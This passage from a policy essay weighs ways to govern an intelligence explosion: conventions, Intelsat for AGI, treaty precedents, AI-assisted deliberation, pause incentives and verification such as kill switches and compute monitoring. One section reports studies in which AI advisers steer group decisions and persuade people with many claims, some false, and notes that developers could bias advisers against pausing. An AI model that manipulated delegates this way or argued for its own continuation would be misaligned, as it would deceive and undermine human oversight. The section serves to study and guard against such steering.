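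Wei Dai also objected that the model would reward founders and early investors for increasing the risk to everyone. Bostrom replied that it would be wrong to punish people afterwards for investing under the existing rules, and that governments could still tax extreme gains more heavily. Another reader thought that foreign governments could no longer trust any American guarantee under President Trump. Bostrom pointed out that international investors still want American assets and that yields on 30-year US government bonds are not especially high by historical standards. But investors could trust the United States to repay its bonds without trusting it to leave foreigners with a say over the most powerful technology in the world.

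Another objection is that a company controlling AGI could become strong enough to prevent any later reform. That would be a problem because Bostrom intends the model to be transitional. The model also has no equivalent of the five-year deadline in Intelsat for AGI.

### One government, after consultation

The case for leaving the decision to the US government, as MacAskill's convention probably would, is speed and clear responsibility. A president can act within hours, without assembling a coalition, and American voters know whom to blame if the decision is bad. The drawback is that those voters are about 4% of the people the decision would affect.

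In Forethought's text, MacAskill rejects a larger role for other countries because he considers it much less feasible. This is hard to reconcile with Intelsat for AGI, which he published in the same month. Under that plan, several allies acting together can block the most important decisions, yet Forethought calls it "unusually feasible" for an international AGI project. Perhaps he expects the United States to accept more constraints in return for its allies' money and chips than for their attendance at a meeting. If so, the convention could offer some of the same things. MacAskill's own work at least gives a reason to ask for more than consultation.

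### Power and consent

The four answers would treat countries very differently.

| | Intelsat for AGI | Finnveden's convention | Open Global Investment | MacAskill's convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | States, by equity | 1,000 people, by national population | Shareholders, by number and class of share | Probably only the US government |
| US share of votes | 52% or more | 4.2% | Depends on purchases | All |
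| India's share of votes | About 1% if reserved equity votes, plus what it buys | 17.8% | Depends on purchases | None |
| Can others overrule the United States? | No, though they may be able to block it | Yes, on paper | Not as the host government | No |

The best argument for letting votes follow power is that if other countries insist on a world parliament, the United States may go ahead alone, leaving them without a vote. In the footnotes to *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, MacAskill admits that his plan underrepresents most of humanity, but thinks it might be the best that is feasible. He adds that he has become more hesitant about any international project, partly because he now expects the software feedback loop to have a smaller effect.

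MacAskill and Hadshar add that the first steps away from dictatorship matter most. Going from one ruler to an electorate of 100 million multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, whereas going from several hundred million to all 8 billion multiplies it by only ten or so. This reasoning suits their concern, which is the variety of moral views in a government, but it is a poor way to judge whose interests the government will protect. The nine founding countries have about 770 million people, and the more than 7 billion people elsewhere would have to rely on those countries' goodwill.

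The best argument for representation is that countries without votes still have power. MacAskill and Hadshar warn that outsiders who feared being ruled by an AGI project might steal its model weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack its data centres. Votes in Intelsat for AGI match countries' power over money and chips quite well, but match their military power much less well. Of the nine countries with nuclear weapons, only the United States and the United Kingdom are founders.

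MacAskill proposes offering outsiders benefits instead of votes. Countries in good standing would get a share of the profits, access to some of the AI, and a promise that members would not use it to violate their sovereignty. This might satisfy a small country that could never have built AGI itself. China or Russia would want to know what would happen if the members broke that promise. Under the draft treaty, the members would decide who was in good standing and how to enforce the agreement.

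Consent also matters because everyone would share the risk. One of Bostrom's critics said it would be wrong to gamble on behalf of people who had never been asked, even with a 99% chance of a wonderful outcome and a 1% chance of extinction. Bostrom replied that his paper compares ways of developing AGI and does not address whether to develop it. That is a fair limit for a paper, but a convention would have to address whether to develop AGI, since a permanent halt would be one of its options.

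A body that represents the world could pass a halt that no powerful country would obey. If votes are instead weighted by power, the body could approve a gamble that most people reject. One way to reduce both problems is to require majorities in two chambers for major decisions. One would be a chamber of states with weighted votes, as in Intelsat for AGI, and the other an assembly chosen by population. Some of the organisations on Posner's list already divide their voters into chambers, and the founders' test is a limited version of the same idea.

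Two chambers would deadlock more often than one, so the rules would have to specify what happens then. Under the draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI, a deadlock stops the members from deploying a new model, which is cautious, but it also stops them from finding that a country has broken the rules, which is risky. A convention could require both majorities for steps that nobody can undo, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model, and let either chamber extend the pause for a few weeks. The weighted chamber could decide everything else, so ordinary business would need only one vote. The United States would give up more than it does in MacAskill's plan, but much less than in Finnveden's, and the rest of the world would have a veto over irreversible steps.

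## Could a convention decide well in a month?

MacAskill would give delegates a month to draft treaties on about ten subjects. Negotiators of comparable agreements took between two months and more than two years, usually to produce a single text, and most started from a draft or plan others had prepared. MacAskill expects better AI to make up much of the difference.

### The historical record

The table covers five agreements and one failure, the American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control.

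| | Preparation | Negotiation | In force | Who wrote the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution, 1787 | 8 months from the Annapolis meeting | Almost 4 months | 9 months later | Two committees of the convention, starting from Virginia's plan |
| UN Charter, 1945 | More than 5 years | 2 months | 4 months later | Committees of the conference, starting from a draft by four great powers |
| Intelsat, interim agreement, 1964 | 15 months from the American commitment to the American law | Up to 2 years | On signature | The United States and a few allies |
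| Intelsat, definitive agreement, 1971 | More than 4 years under the interim terms | 27 months | 21 months later | A working group, starting from a Japanese and Australian compromise |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Almost 5 years, including a framework treaty | 9 months | 15 months later | A UN working group |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | 5 months | 6 months | Never | American advisers, then Bernard Baruch |

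The Philadelphia convention of 1787 was the least prepared of the successful cases. Virginia's delegates brought a plan for a two-chamber legislature, an executive and national courts. James Madison contributed most to the plan, and Encyclopedia Virginia's *The Virginia Plan* traces his interest in constitutions back to 1776. Even so, a month after the convention opened, the delegates had rejected a rival plan from New Jersey but had no draft constitution. They did not settle how to share seats between large and small states until mid-July.

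A committee then wrote the first working draft (Ewald 2011, *Early Drafts of the U.S. Constitution*). This took about two weeks, and another committee polished the final version in only two days in September, according to the dates in Quill Project's *A Brief Guide to 1787*. Teaching American History's *Twelve Crucial Days in the Life of the Convention* counts 88 days, and the delegates spent most of them arguing. They had not expected to stay so long, and they came to see that revising the Articles of Confederation would not be enough (Teaching American History, *Tuesday May 29 Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787*).

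The 1945 San Francisco conference is the best precedent for a short meeting. Fifty countries agreed on the UN Charter in two months, although every part of it needed a two-thirds majority. By the United Nations' count, 850 delegates took part, or 3,500 people including advisers and staff. But planning had begun in December 1939, according to *One of the great moments of history*. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China had spent seven weeks at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington working out the main proposals, and governments had submitted nearly 700 pages of comments and amendments. The United Nations' *The San Francisco Conference* says that full meetings are only the final stage of such a conference, after committees have done much of the work.

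Intelsat's members twice tried something close to a one-month convention. The United States committed to a worldwide satellite network in May 1961, partly because it wanted a quick victory in the space race. Congress passed the necessary law in August 1962, and two years later the United States signed interim terms with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Forethought attributes this speed to American urgency, the small number of parties (the Europeans bargained as a bloc) and the decision to leave the hardest disagreements for a later, definitive agreement. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969.

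The definitive agreement took much longer. Intelsat's governing committee set out the alternatives in December 1968, and delegates met from 24 February to 21 March 1969. They first settled an agenda and rules of procedure, and ended by leaving a preparatory committee to narrow the proposals. A second conference, lasting just over a month in early 1970, produced a promising compromise but no finished text. A working group spent the rest of the year drafting, and a third conference agreed on the text in May 1971. These delegates had years of experience with the interim system, and satellites were a much narrower subject than anything on MacAskill's list.

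The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, met in Montreal for only a few days, but they had been working on the text since December 1986. They also had a framework treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed countries to cooperate but contained few firm duties. The protocol's first target was only to halve the use of the main ozone-destroying gases by the end of the 1990s. Members could later tighten the limits by vote, and in 1990 they agreed to phase those gases out.

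The Baruch Plan failed even though it was drafted in advance. In about two months, American advisers including Robert Oppenheimer wrote a proposal for an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work. Bernard Baruch, who presented it to the UN in June 1946, added punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first, but the United States would do so only once the controls were working. Ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission supported the plan in December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and it never took effect. More time for drafting would not have settled which country should take the first risk. MacAskill's convention is better in this respect because the leading country promises to pause first.

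### What a month allows

These cases suggest that a month is enough to amend and approve an existing text, and perhaps to settle one or two serious disagreements, but not to write ten treaties from scratch. Even this may be optimistic. People remember Philadelphia and San Francisco because those negotiations succeeded, but plenty of well-prepared negotiations fail.

MacAskill expects much of the drafting to happen beforehand, so he could accept this. But early drafting gives power to whoever does it. Four governments wrote the Dumbarton Oaks proposals, and the other countries at San Francisco could only try to amend them. The interim Intelsat agreement was reached quickly partly because the United States kept developing countries out of the talks, expecting them to prefer one vote per country. If the US government alone wrote the drafts for an AI convention, other delegates would have a month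 to find the problems in them. A drafting group that included China and some countries without advanced AI would be slower, but it could start years ahead, when delays would matter less.

After the convention, the treaty would still have to come into force. The UN Charter did so quickly, on 24 October 1945, four months after it was signed. At ten times today's pace, four months would bring more than three years of progress, and the 21 months that Intelsat's members took would bring over 17 years. Governments can avoid this delay by agreeing to apply a treaty provisionally while their legislatures consider it. They applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade this way from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. Governments would also have to authorize their delegates beforehand to agree to this.

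Ordinary scheduling delays could also use up much of the month. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that American regulators held a key meeting on emergency approval of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law required 15 days' notice of such meetings. If a convention's members had to wait two weeks for a committee at home to meet, getting one answer would take half the month.

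### Randomly chosen citizens

Finnveden's convention could fill its thousand seats by lottery. Ordinary people have judged technical questions fairly well when organisers gave them enough time and a clear task.

In 2017, South Korea used a process close to MacAskill's plan to decide a question about nuclear power. President Moon Jae-in had campaigned against nuclear power. His government suspended work on two half-built reactors and promised to follow a citizens' panel's decision on whether to finish them. The organisers surveyed about 20,000 people and invited 500 of them to join the panel, and 471 took part to the end. They studied the question for a month, using material from both sides, and finished with a three-day meeting.

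At the start, 36.6% of participants wanted to complete the reactors, 27.6% wanted to cancel them and 35.8% were undecided. At the end, 59.5% voted to complete them and 40.5% to cancel them. Both sides had gained support from the undecided, not only the more popular one. The government accepted the result, which the president had not wanted, and construction resumed.

So citizens can decide a hard question during a time-limited pause. But these citizens had the whole month for one question with two possible answers, and the process took about three months including preparation.

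The UK's data protection regulator and a group of health researchers ran two citizens' juries on AI in 2019, each with 18 people over five days. The jurors considered whether an AI system should be as accurate as possible or able to explain its decisions. They preferred accuracy for medical uses such as diagnosing strokes, but gave more weight to explanations for recruitment and criminal justice. They could therefore judge AI use by use. The regulator drew on their views in its guidance to companies the following year, a much smaller effect than deciding whether to build two reactors.

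The Global Assembly of 2021 is the closest precedent for Finnveden's convention. Its organisers chose 100 people from 49 countries by a lottery based on where the world's population lives. Members spent 68 hours over eleven weeks discussing the climate crisis online, and their declaration went to the UN climate conference in Glasgow. The assembly showed that people with no common language can produce a joint text. However, the governments in Glasgow did not have to respond, and it is hard to find any effect of the declaration on what they agreed.

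If delegates gave 68 hours to each of ten subjects, they would need 680 hours, or 85 eight-hour days. That would fit in Finnveden's year but not in MacAskill's month, which has about 176 working hours.

### Help with reaching agreement

MacAskill wants to wait partly so that better AI advisers can be available. AI systems can already help people agree, but researchers have mostly tested them on small groups of strangers for a few minutes at a time.

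The best known is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts statements (32, for example) that the whole group might accept. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system counts those predicted rankings as votes to choose the leading statements. Members rank these themselves, criticise the winner, and then rank revised versions.

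The 5,734 people in the original experiments preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together afterwards, according to *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). But the preference was modest, at just over 56% according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), where 50% would mean that people liked both equally.

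*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), co-written by designers of the system, acknowledges the system's limits. The groups had at most five members. The machine wrote a statement in seconds, while human mediators took minutes, but each question still took about 15 minutes because people had to read and write. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies the same bottleneck and proposes AI representatives that would deliberate on people's behalf. That would save a lot of time, but delegates who had not followed the argument would find it hard to defend the resulting treaty at home.

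For larger groups, Tessler and colleagues suggest working in stages. A thousand people would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement of common ground for each table, then for each group of ten tables, then for all ten groups together. This would suit Finnveden's thousand members, who could check the statement at each stage. Nobody has yet shown that it works. One risk is that a view held by two people at every table, and so by 200 members in all, could be lost at the first stage.

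The method of counting the predicted votes also affects how much power each person has. An earlier version of the system tried several rules, from equal weight for everyone to weight only for the person who disagreed most. The later version represented majorities and minorities in proportion at first, but gave minorities extra weight after the round of criticism. A convention might want that, but its members should make the choice, since the weighting is in effect another voting rule.

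Diplomats might also miss the chance to build trust, since participants in these experiments never spoke to each other. Keeping them apart did protect them from social pressure. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also cites Volpe's objection that a machine built to maximise consensus may work against free deliberation. In treaty talks, such a machine might win everyone's agreement with wording too vague to enforce.

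*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could help groups reach a correct decision. In the学experiment, 138 groups of three had to hire the best of three candidates. Each person had some facts that the other two did not, and a group could identify the best candidate only by pooling them. In some groups, an AI facilitator that had not been given the right answer summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against a hasty consensus. The share of groups that unanimously chose the best candidate was 32.6% without the facilitator and 56.5% with it, whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

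This is a large improvement for a cheap tool, but part of it may have come from getting people to agree, since success required all three votes and the facilitator made unanimity much more likely. Even with a shared facilitator, groups mentioned an average of only 2.3 of the six private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 for groups without AI. The participants were strangers who would all earn a bonus if they chose correctly, while delegates from rival governments would have reasons to keep secrets.

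Questions about values are different because they have no right answer. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) had 879 people, again in groups of three, divide $7,200 of real money among charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement. Participants still preferred having one, mainly because they felt more included, although quiet members did not speak more. The facilitators also shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points, and people reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the AI was influencing the outcome. The researchers all work at Google DeepMind, so the finding is awkward for their employer.

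A convention would face both kinds of question. These experiments suggest that AI would be more useful for collecting what delegates know about, say, detecting hidden data centres than for deciding how to share the profits of superintelligence.

### Forecasting what a treaty would do

Delegates would also want to know what would happen if they adopted a particular rule. AI has improved very quickly at forecasting. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a leading forecasting competition, for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the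 best human forecasters*. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the British government has already hired one AI forecasting company, Mantic.

These results call for caution, partly because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to estimate how they would do today. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* compares this to a race that the humans left two years ago. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in making this criticism, but the institute concedes the point and planned a new human round for the autumn. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, considers tournament wins closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests.

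Dominus (2026) makes a more technical objection in *The Copier Line*. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters see the current price on a prediction market, which is a good forecast. By August, none of the 527 forecasters the benchmark had tested had clearly beaten that price, and most would have done better by copying it. A convention would have no such price for most of its questions.

The bigger problem is the type of question a treaty negotiator needs answered, such as whether a limit on training runs would reduce the risk of catastrophe over the next twenty years. Answering it requires forecasting cause and effect, forecasting over a long period, and forecasting AI itself. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists all three among the abilities that AI forecasters have yet to prove. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions ("if this happens,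 how likely is that?") about a year ago, it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Both human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year.

For now, AI forecasters would help more with the politics of a treaty than with its effects. For example, they could estimate how likely a parliament is to ratify the treaty within six months with each of two versions of a clause. Such questions have short deadlines and plenty of precedents, and with good forecasts delegates could avoid wasting a week on a text that their own countries wouldn't ratify.

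### The risk of steering

AI that explains options clearly can also talk people into one of them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions compared AI with human persuaders of increasing skill in nearly 19,000 written conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). Each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again.

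| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice conversations | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | Choice of issues and about 8 hours of paid research | 4.6 |

After eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, 43 of the debaters tried again and still trailed by 4.1 points. When participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a conversation with an AI raised the average gift by about 21p, compared with 7p for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

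Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. If 400 of Finnveden's thousand members opposed a treaty and responded in the same way, AI would win over 192 of them and human advocates 96 to 136. That difference of 56 to 96 members could easily decide a close vote.

Real delegates would probably be harder to persuade, because many would have instructions from their governments and all of them would hear from opponents too. But knowledge gave only limited protection. AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less informed participants and still 5.4 among better informed ones. AI's effect did fade, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, but that would not help much because a convention would vote within days.

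How the AI persuaded people is also worrying. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the total number of claims predicted its success better than the number of accurate claims. Participants could barely tell when it was giving them false information.

The companies that build these systems would have an enormous stake in the convention's decisions, including whether they may continue. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could tilt a debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every side has equal access to the models. A company could do this without cheating. If its staff believe that a long pause is unrealistic, they may train a model to treat that as common sense, and the model's summaries would then make a pause look eccentric. Parisi and colleagues found measurable steering in a discussion about charities, where the developer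 had nothing obvious to gain.

Waiting, as MacAskill argues for, therefore has a drawback that he does not consider. By the time AI is good enough to help with ten treaties, it will probably also be better at persuading delegates, and the most capable adviser may be the system whose future they are debating.

### Safeguards

One remedy is to use advisers from several developers. Some of the best AI forecasters combine models from different companies and have them debate the answer, which is some evidence that this approach improves accuracy. But none of the experiments above tested whether the biases of advisers from several developers cancel out when a group consults them together. They might not, because leading AI companies would all lose from a long halt. A panel would therefore need at least one adviser that a university or a public body had trained or adjusted itself.

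Publishing the advisers' instructions is easy and worth doing, but it would not be enough. Parisi and colleagues published their prompts, which asked the AI to do things such as summarise the discussion or prevent a premature consensus. Anyone reading them would have expected a neutral facilitator, yet the AI still changed where the money went. Bias of this kind comes from a model's training, and outsiders cannot detect it by reading the instructions.

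Limiting what the AI does is safer. Córdova and colleagues did not give their facilitator information about the candidates' qualities, so it could help the group pool information without favouring any candidate. A convention could not remove what an AI has already learned about superintelligence, but it could restrict the AI to tasks such as recording proposals, finding contradictions between drafts and listing delegations that had not spoken.

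A speed limit has the best direct evidence. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and wait about a minute and a half before each reply, it lost its advantage over the coached debaters but was still as persuasive as they were. A slow adviser would also be much less useful in a one-month meeting. The limit makes most sense for conversations about how to vote, and isn't needed for tasks such as translating documents.

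Tessler and colleagues propose letting participants see the machine's predictions of their votes and correct any mistakes. They also suggest using other AI systems as critics. In a 2022 experiment, AI critics helped people find more flaws in summaries, but a treaty is much longer and its flaws may take years to appear. Nobody has tried either idea in a negotiation between governments.

A convention could also have some groups of delegates work without AI. Parisi and colleagues could measure the steering only because they had unassisted groups for comparison. If half of a thousand delegates worked without AI and reached clearly different conclusions from the other half, everyone would have a reason to reconsider before voting. A convention of only a few dozen delegates would learn little from such a comparison.

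Whatever the safeguards, AI would be most useful before the convention opens. Governments could have several systems draft rival versions of each treaty now and give lawyers and engineers months to look for mistakes. Once the panel declared that the explosion had begun, newer systems could check those drafts against the latest evidence, and delegates could spend their month on the clauses still in dispute.

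## Why would the leader agree to stop?

None of this preparation matters if the country in front refuses to pause. It has the most to gain by carrying on, because an intelligence explosion could turn a small head start into an overwhelming advantage. For the same reason, it could sign a treaty during the pause and ignore it a year later, when nobody would be strong enough to enforce it.

MacAskill raises both objections in Forethought's text of the convention. He replies that a month's pause would matter little if the lead is much longer, and that pausing would make other countries less likely to steal model weights, cut off supplies or attack. He also expects political leaders to be uneasy about an intelligence explosion, because they hold power now and cannot tell whether they would keep it. They might also accept giving up a small part of enormous gains because they believe in cooperation.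 If leaders still hesitated, AI researchers could form a union and refuse to work past the trigger unless the United States kept its promise.

The reply about theft and attack is strong if other countries can do those things. The one about uneasy leaders could count for or against stopping, since a president who fears losing power may want the most powerful AI for himself. A researchers' strike would be weakest when MacAskill needs it, because by then AI would be doing much of the researchers' work.

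MacAskill says that the United States might keep to the treaties voluntarily, though this is only a hope. He says negotiators could also build in guarantees, for example by agreeing that all further development will take place in an international project.

### How long is the lead?

MacAskill's best guess is that the leader will be more than a month ahead. This looks right for the United States and China. In late 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimated that China's best models scored about as well across dozens of tests as American models had six and a half months earlier. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at six to seven months. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months.

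The US lead over China looks much smaller in Bloomberg Intelligence's figures. It reported on 5 October that the best Chinese model was only 3% behind on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, compared with 15% earlier in the year (The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026). DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. This doesn't contradict the other estimates, because a few points on one benchmark can represent months of work. Measuring the lead in months is also more useful for planning a pause.

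But all these figures describe a race in which nobody has stopped. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that people should ask how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. Chinese companies get some of their progress from American ones, for instance through distillation (training a model on another model's answers), smuggled chips and espionage. ChinaTalk estimates that on their own they would be 13 to 14 months behind.

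Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows how this affects a pause. A follower advances at a speed a through its own research, and also closes a fraction δ of the gap G each month by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months, assuming that a stays constant. The follower slows down as it gets closer, because there is less left to copy. In Gan's main example, which also lets research speed up over time, a follower six months behind gets 81% of its progress from the leader at first and needs 12 months to catch up. However, the 12 months is an assumption borrowed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan worked out the 81% from it. The example shows that a six-month lead could buy a year, not that it would.

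A lead could also vanish much faster. If the follower reached ten times today's pace while the leader was paused, it would take 18 days to make the progress that now takes six months. MacAskill's reply therefore works only if the pause comes before the follower has its own intelligence explosion.

Leads between American companies are probably shorter. OpenAI's leaders said that even its September pause put it at a disadvantage. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a company pausing alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Investors add to the pressure. The Information estimates that Anthropic's agreements for computing power totaled as much as $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A national pause would remove much of this problem by stopping all the American companies at once.

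There is also no agreement on how long a lead has to be before a country can give up some of it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument that the United States should build a healthy lead so it can "cash in" parts of it for safety. When Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer (*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, put the US lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". MacAskill would take the same figure as a reason why the country can give up one month. If governments don't name a sufficient lead in advance, they can always say that the current one is too short.

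### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show what the leader's decision depends on. Suppose the leader values staying in front at 100, being overtaken at 40, and a disaster such as losing control of AI at 0. The chance of disaster is 20% if both countries carry on, 18% if one of them pauses for a month, and 15% if both pause for a month. With no lead, the leader has a 50% chance of being overtaken, and each month of lead halves that chance. A country that pauses alone loses a month relative to the other.

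If d is the chance of disaster and L is the lead in months after the pause, the leader can expect

(1 − d) × (100 − 60 × 0.5^(L+1))

| | Six-month lead | Two-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Both carry on | 79.6 | 74.0 |
| Only the leader pauses | 81.2 | 69.7 |
| Only the rival pauses | 81.8 | 78.9 |
| Both pause | 84.6 | 78.6 |

With a six-month lead, the leader should pause whatever the rival does. Pausing alone raises its chance of being overtaken by less than one percentage point and lowers the chance of disaster by two points. With a two-month lead, pausing alone raises its chance of being overtaken from 12.5% to 25%, so it should carry on if the rival does. It would even gain slightly by cheating on a joint pause (a payoff of 78.9 instead of 78.6), although a joint pause is much better for it than a race. These are the leader's incentives in a prisoner's dilemma, which it can escape only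 if each country can check that the other has paused.

These results depend heavily on two of the assumptions. If a pause by the leader alone does nothing to prevent a disaster, as *Who Can Say No?* suggests for companies, even a leader with a six-month lead does slightly better to continue if its rival continues. If being overtaken is worth 80 instead of 40, a leader with a two-month lead no longer gains by cheating. An agreement to share the benefits of superintelligence would therefore make a pause easier to keep, because the leader would lose less by being overtaken.

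In Gan's model, which adds the cost of monitoring, two countries can sustain a pause if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either of them gains from cooperating. Detection doesn't have to be very reliable. In the main example, a 32% chance of catching a country that cheats in time is enough, because a country that is caught ends up back in a dangerous race.

A pause becomes harder to sustain over time because chips keep accumulating. A follower that began cheating on the first day would need 12 months to catch up, but one that waited two years would need only 5.7 months. As the time to respond shrinks, both countries need more monitoring, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to them. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the countries would not agree to a pause at all unless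 monitoring became cheaper.

The payoffs and monitoring costs are again illustrative, but the pattern suits MacAskill's plan. If catching up takes several months, a rival cannot catch up during a one-month pause, even if nobody notices it cheating. Extending the pause, which his plan allows, is riskier, and delegates would need better monitoring before they did so.

Gan's results also depend on what happens afterwards. With a two-year joint pause, the probability of catastrophe is 7% if the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's AI, and 79% if the other country continues. A pause that ended without an agreement about the next stage might achieve little.

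### Holding the leader to its word

MacAskill's plan for an international AGI project, also published by Forethought, includes several measures to guard against the leader changing its mind. Other researchers have focused on verification.

| Measure | What it would prevent or detect | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the project's data centres outside the United States | An American takeover of all the project's computing power | Only as a proposal |
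| Kill switches available to all nine founders | One country running the project's AI against the others' wishes | Only as a proposal, though operators can already cut the power to a site |
| Encrypted model weights, divided among the founders | Use of the AI without the agreement of six of the nine | The basic cryptography exists, but MacAskill is unsure that the scheme is feasible |
| Exclusion from AI-related trade | Outsiders training very large models or attacking members | Partly, since the United States already restricts chip exports to China |
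| Verification of computing use | Hidden data centres and forbidden work in declared ones | Partly, since satellites can find large sites but many other tools are unfinished |

Dividing the data centres would still leave half of them in the United States, where soldiers could enter the buildings and disconnect a remote switch. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) found kill switches in four of the eight proposals it compared. MacAskill does not say whether one founder could use a switch alone, which would let any of the nine threaten to shut down the project to get its way. The switches would be slower to use but much harder to abuse if a founder needed five others to agree.

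Dividing a model's weights protects it well while it is stored. But a data centre has to put the weights back together to run the model, and whoever controls the building could try to copy them then. American engineers could also use what they had learned to train another model. These measures would delay a takeover and make it obvious, which may be enough if other countries still have some power to respond.

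Trade gives other countries some leverage. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and three companies, two of them South Korean, make the memory those chips need. The Netherlands and South Korea could therefore threaten to stop supplying the United States. But an embargo would cut off only new chips, and a software-driven explosion could run on the chips already installed, so they would have to make the threat early.

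### Checking who has stopped

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into watching known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. Inspectors could watch known chips with tamper-proof cameras, measure their power use and network traffic, and rerun some declared work to see whether the results match. If doubts remained, they could switch the chips off and check that they stayed off. Only a few factories make new chips, so these are fairly easy to track.

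Finding hidden chips is the hardest part of verifying a stop. Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would still leave about a million unaccounted for. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw at least 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip). One image classifier found every such site in its sample but missed all the smaller ones. A government that tried to conceal a site might be able to hide even 100,000 H100s.

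A hidden site with 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would take almost eight years to reach 10^27 operations, the limit in MacAskill's draft treaty. A site with 100,000 such chips would take nine and a half months, so neither could finish a training run of that size during a one-month pause. But in three days the smaller site would pass 10^24 operations, the strictest training limit in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. Today's detection methods therefore suit a short pause in the largest training runs much better than a long ban on smaller ones.

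Research is harder to check than training. AI agents looking for better algorithms run on the same chips as AI that answers customers' questions, and may look much the same from outside the company. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) instead proposes requiring countries to account for all large-scale computing, which it describes as less intrusive than accounting for algorithms or electricity. A pause in an intelligence explosion would probably need both approaches, because a country could obey a ban on large training runs while its AI agents worked out how to do the next one.

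*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that major powers could also find inspections unacceptable, especially at secret research sites, although the START nuclear treaties offer some precedent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods into those a country can use alone, those that require access for inspectors and those that require special hardware. At short notice, countries could use only the first kind, such as studying satellite images. If the pause is to begin as soon as a panel reports its finding, governments need to agree on inspectors' access beforehand.

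### Deterrence by sabotage

A country that doesn't trust the leader to stop could threaten to stop it by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to build superintelligence endangers the others whether it keeps control of the AI or loses it. The others would therefore sabotage the project, and a state that expects this has no reason to start.

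The attacks could escalate from spying to secret tampering with training, then to open cyberattacks on cooling or power, and finally to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the great powers are already in this situation. They think a voluntary moratorium would fail, because armed forces want the dangerous abilities and neither side could check that the other had stopped.

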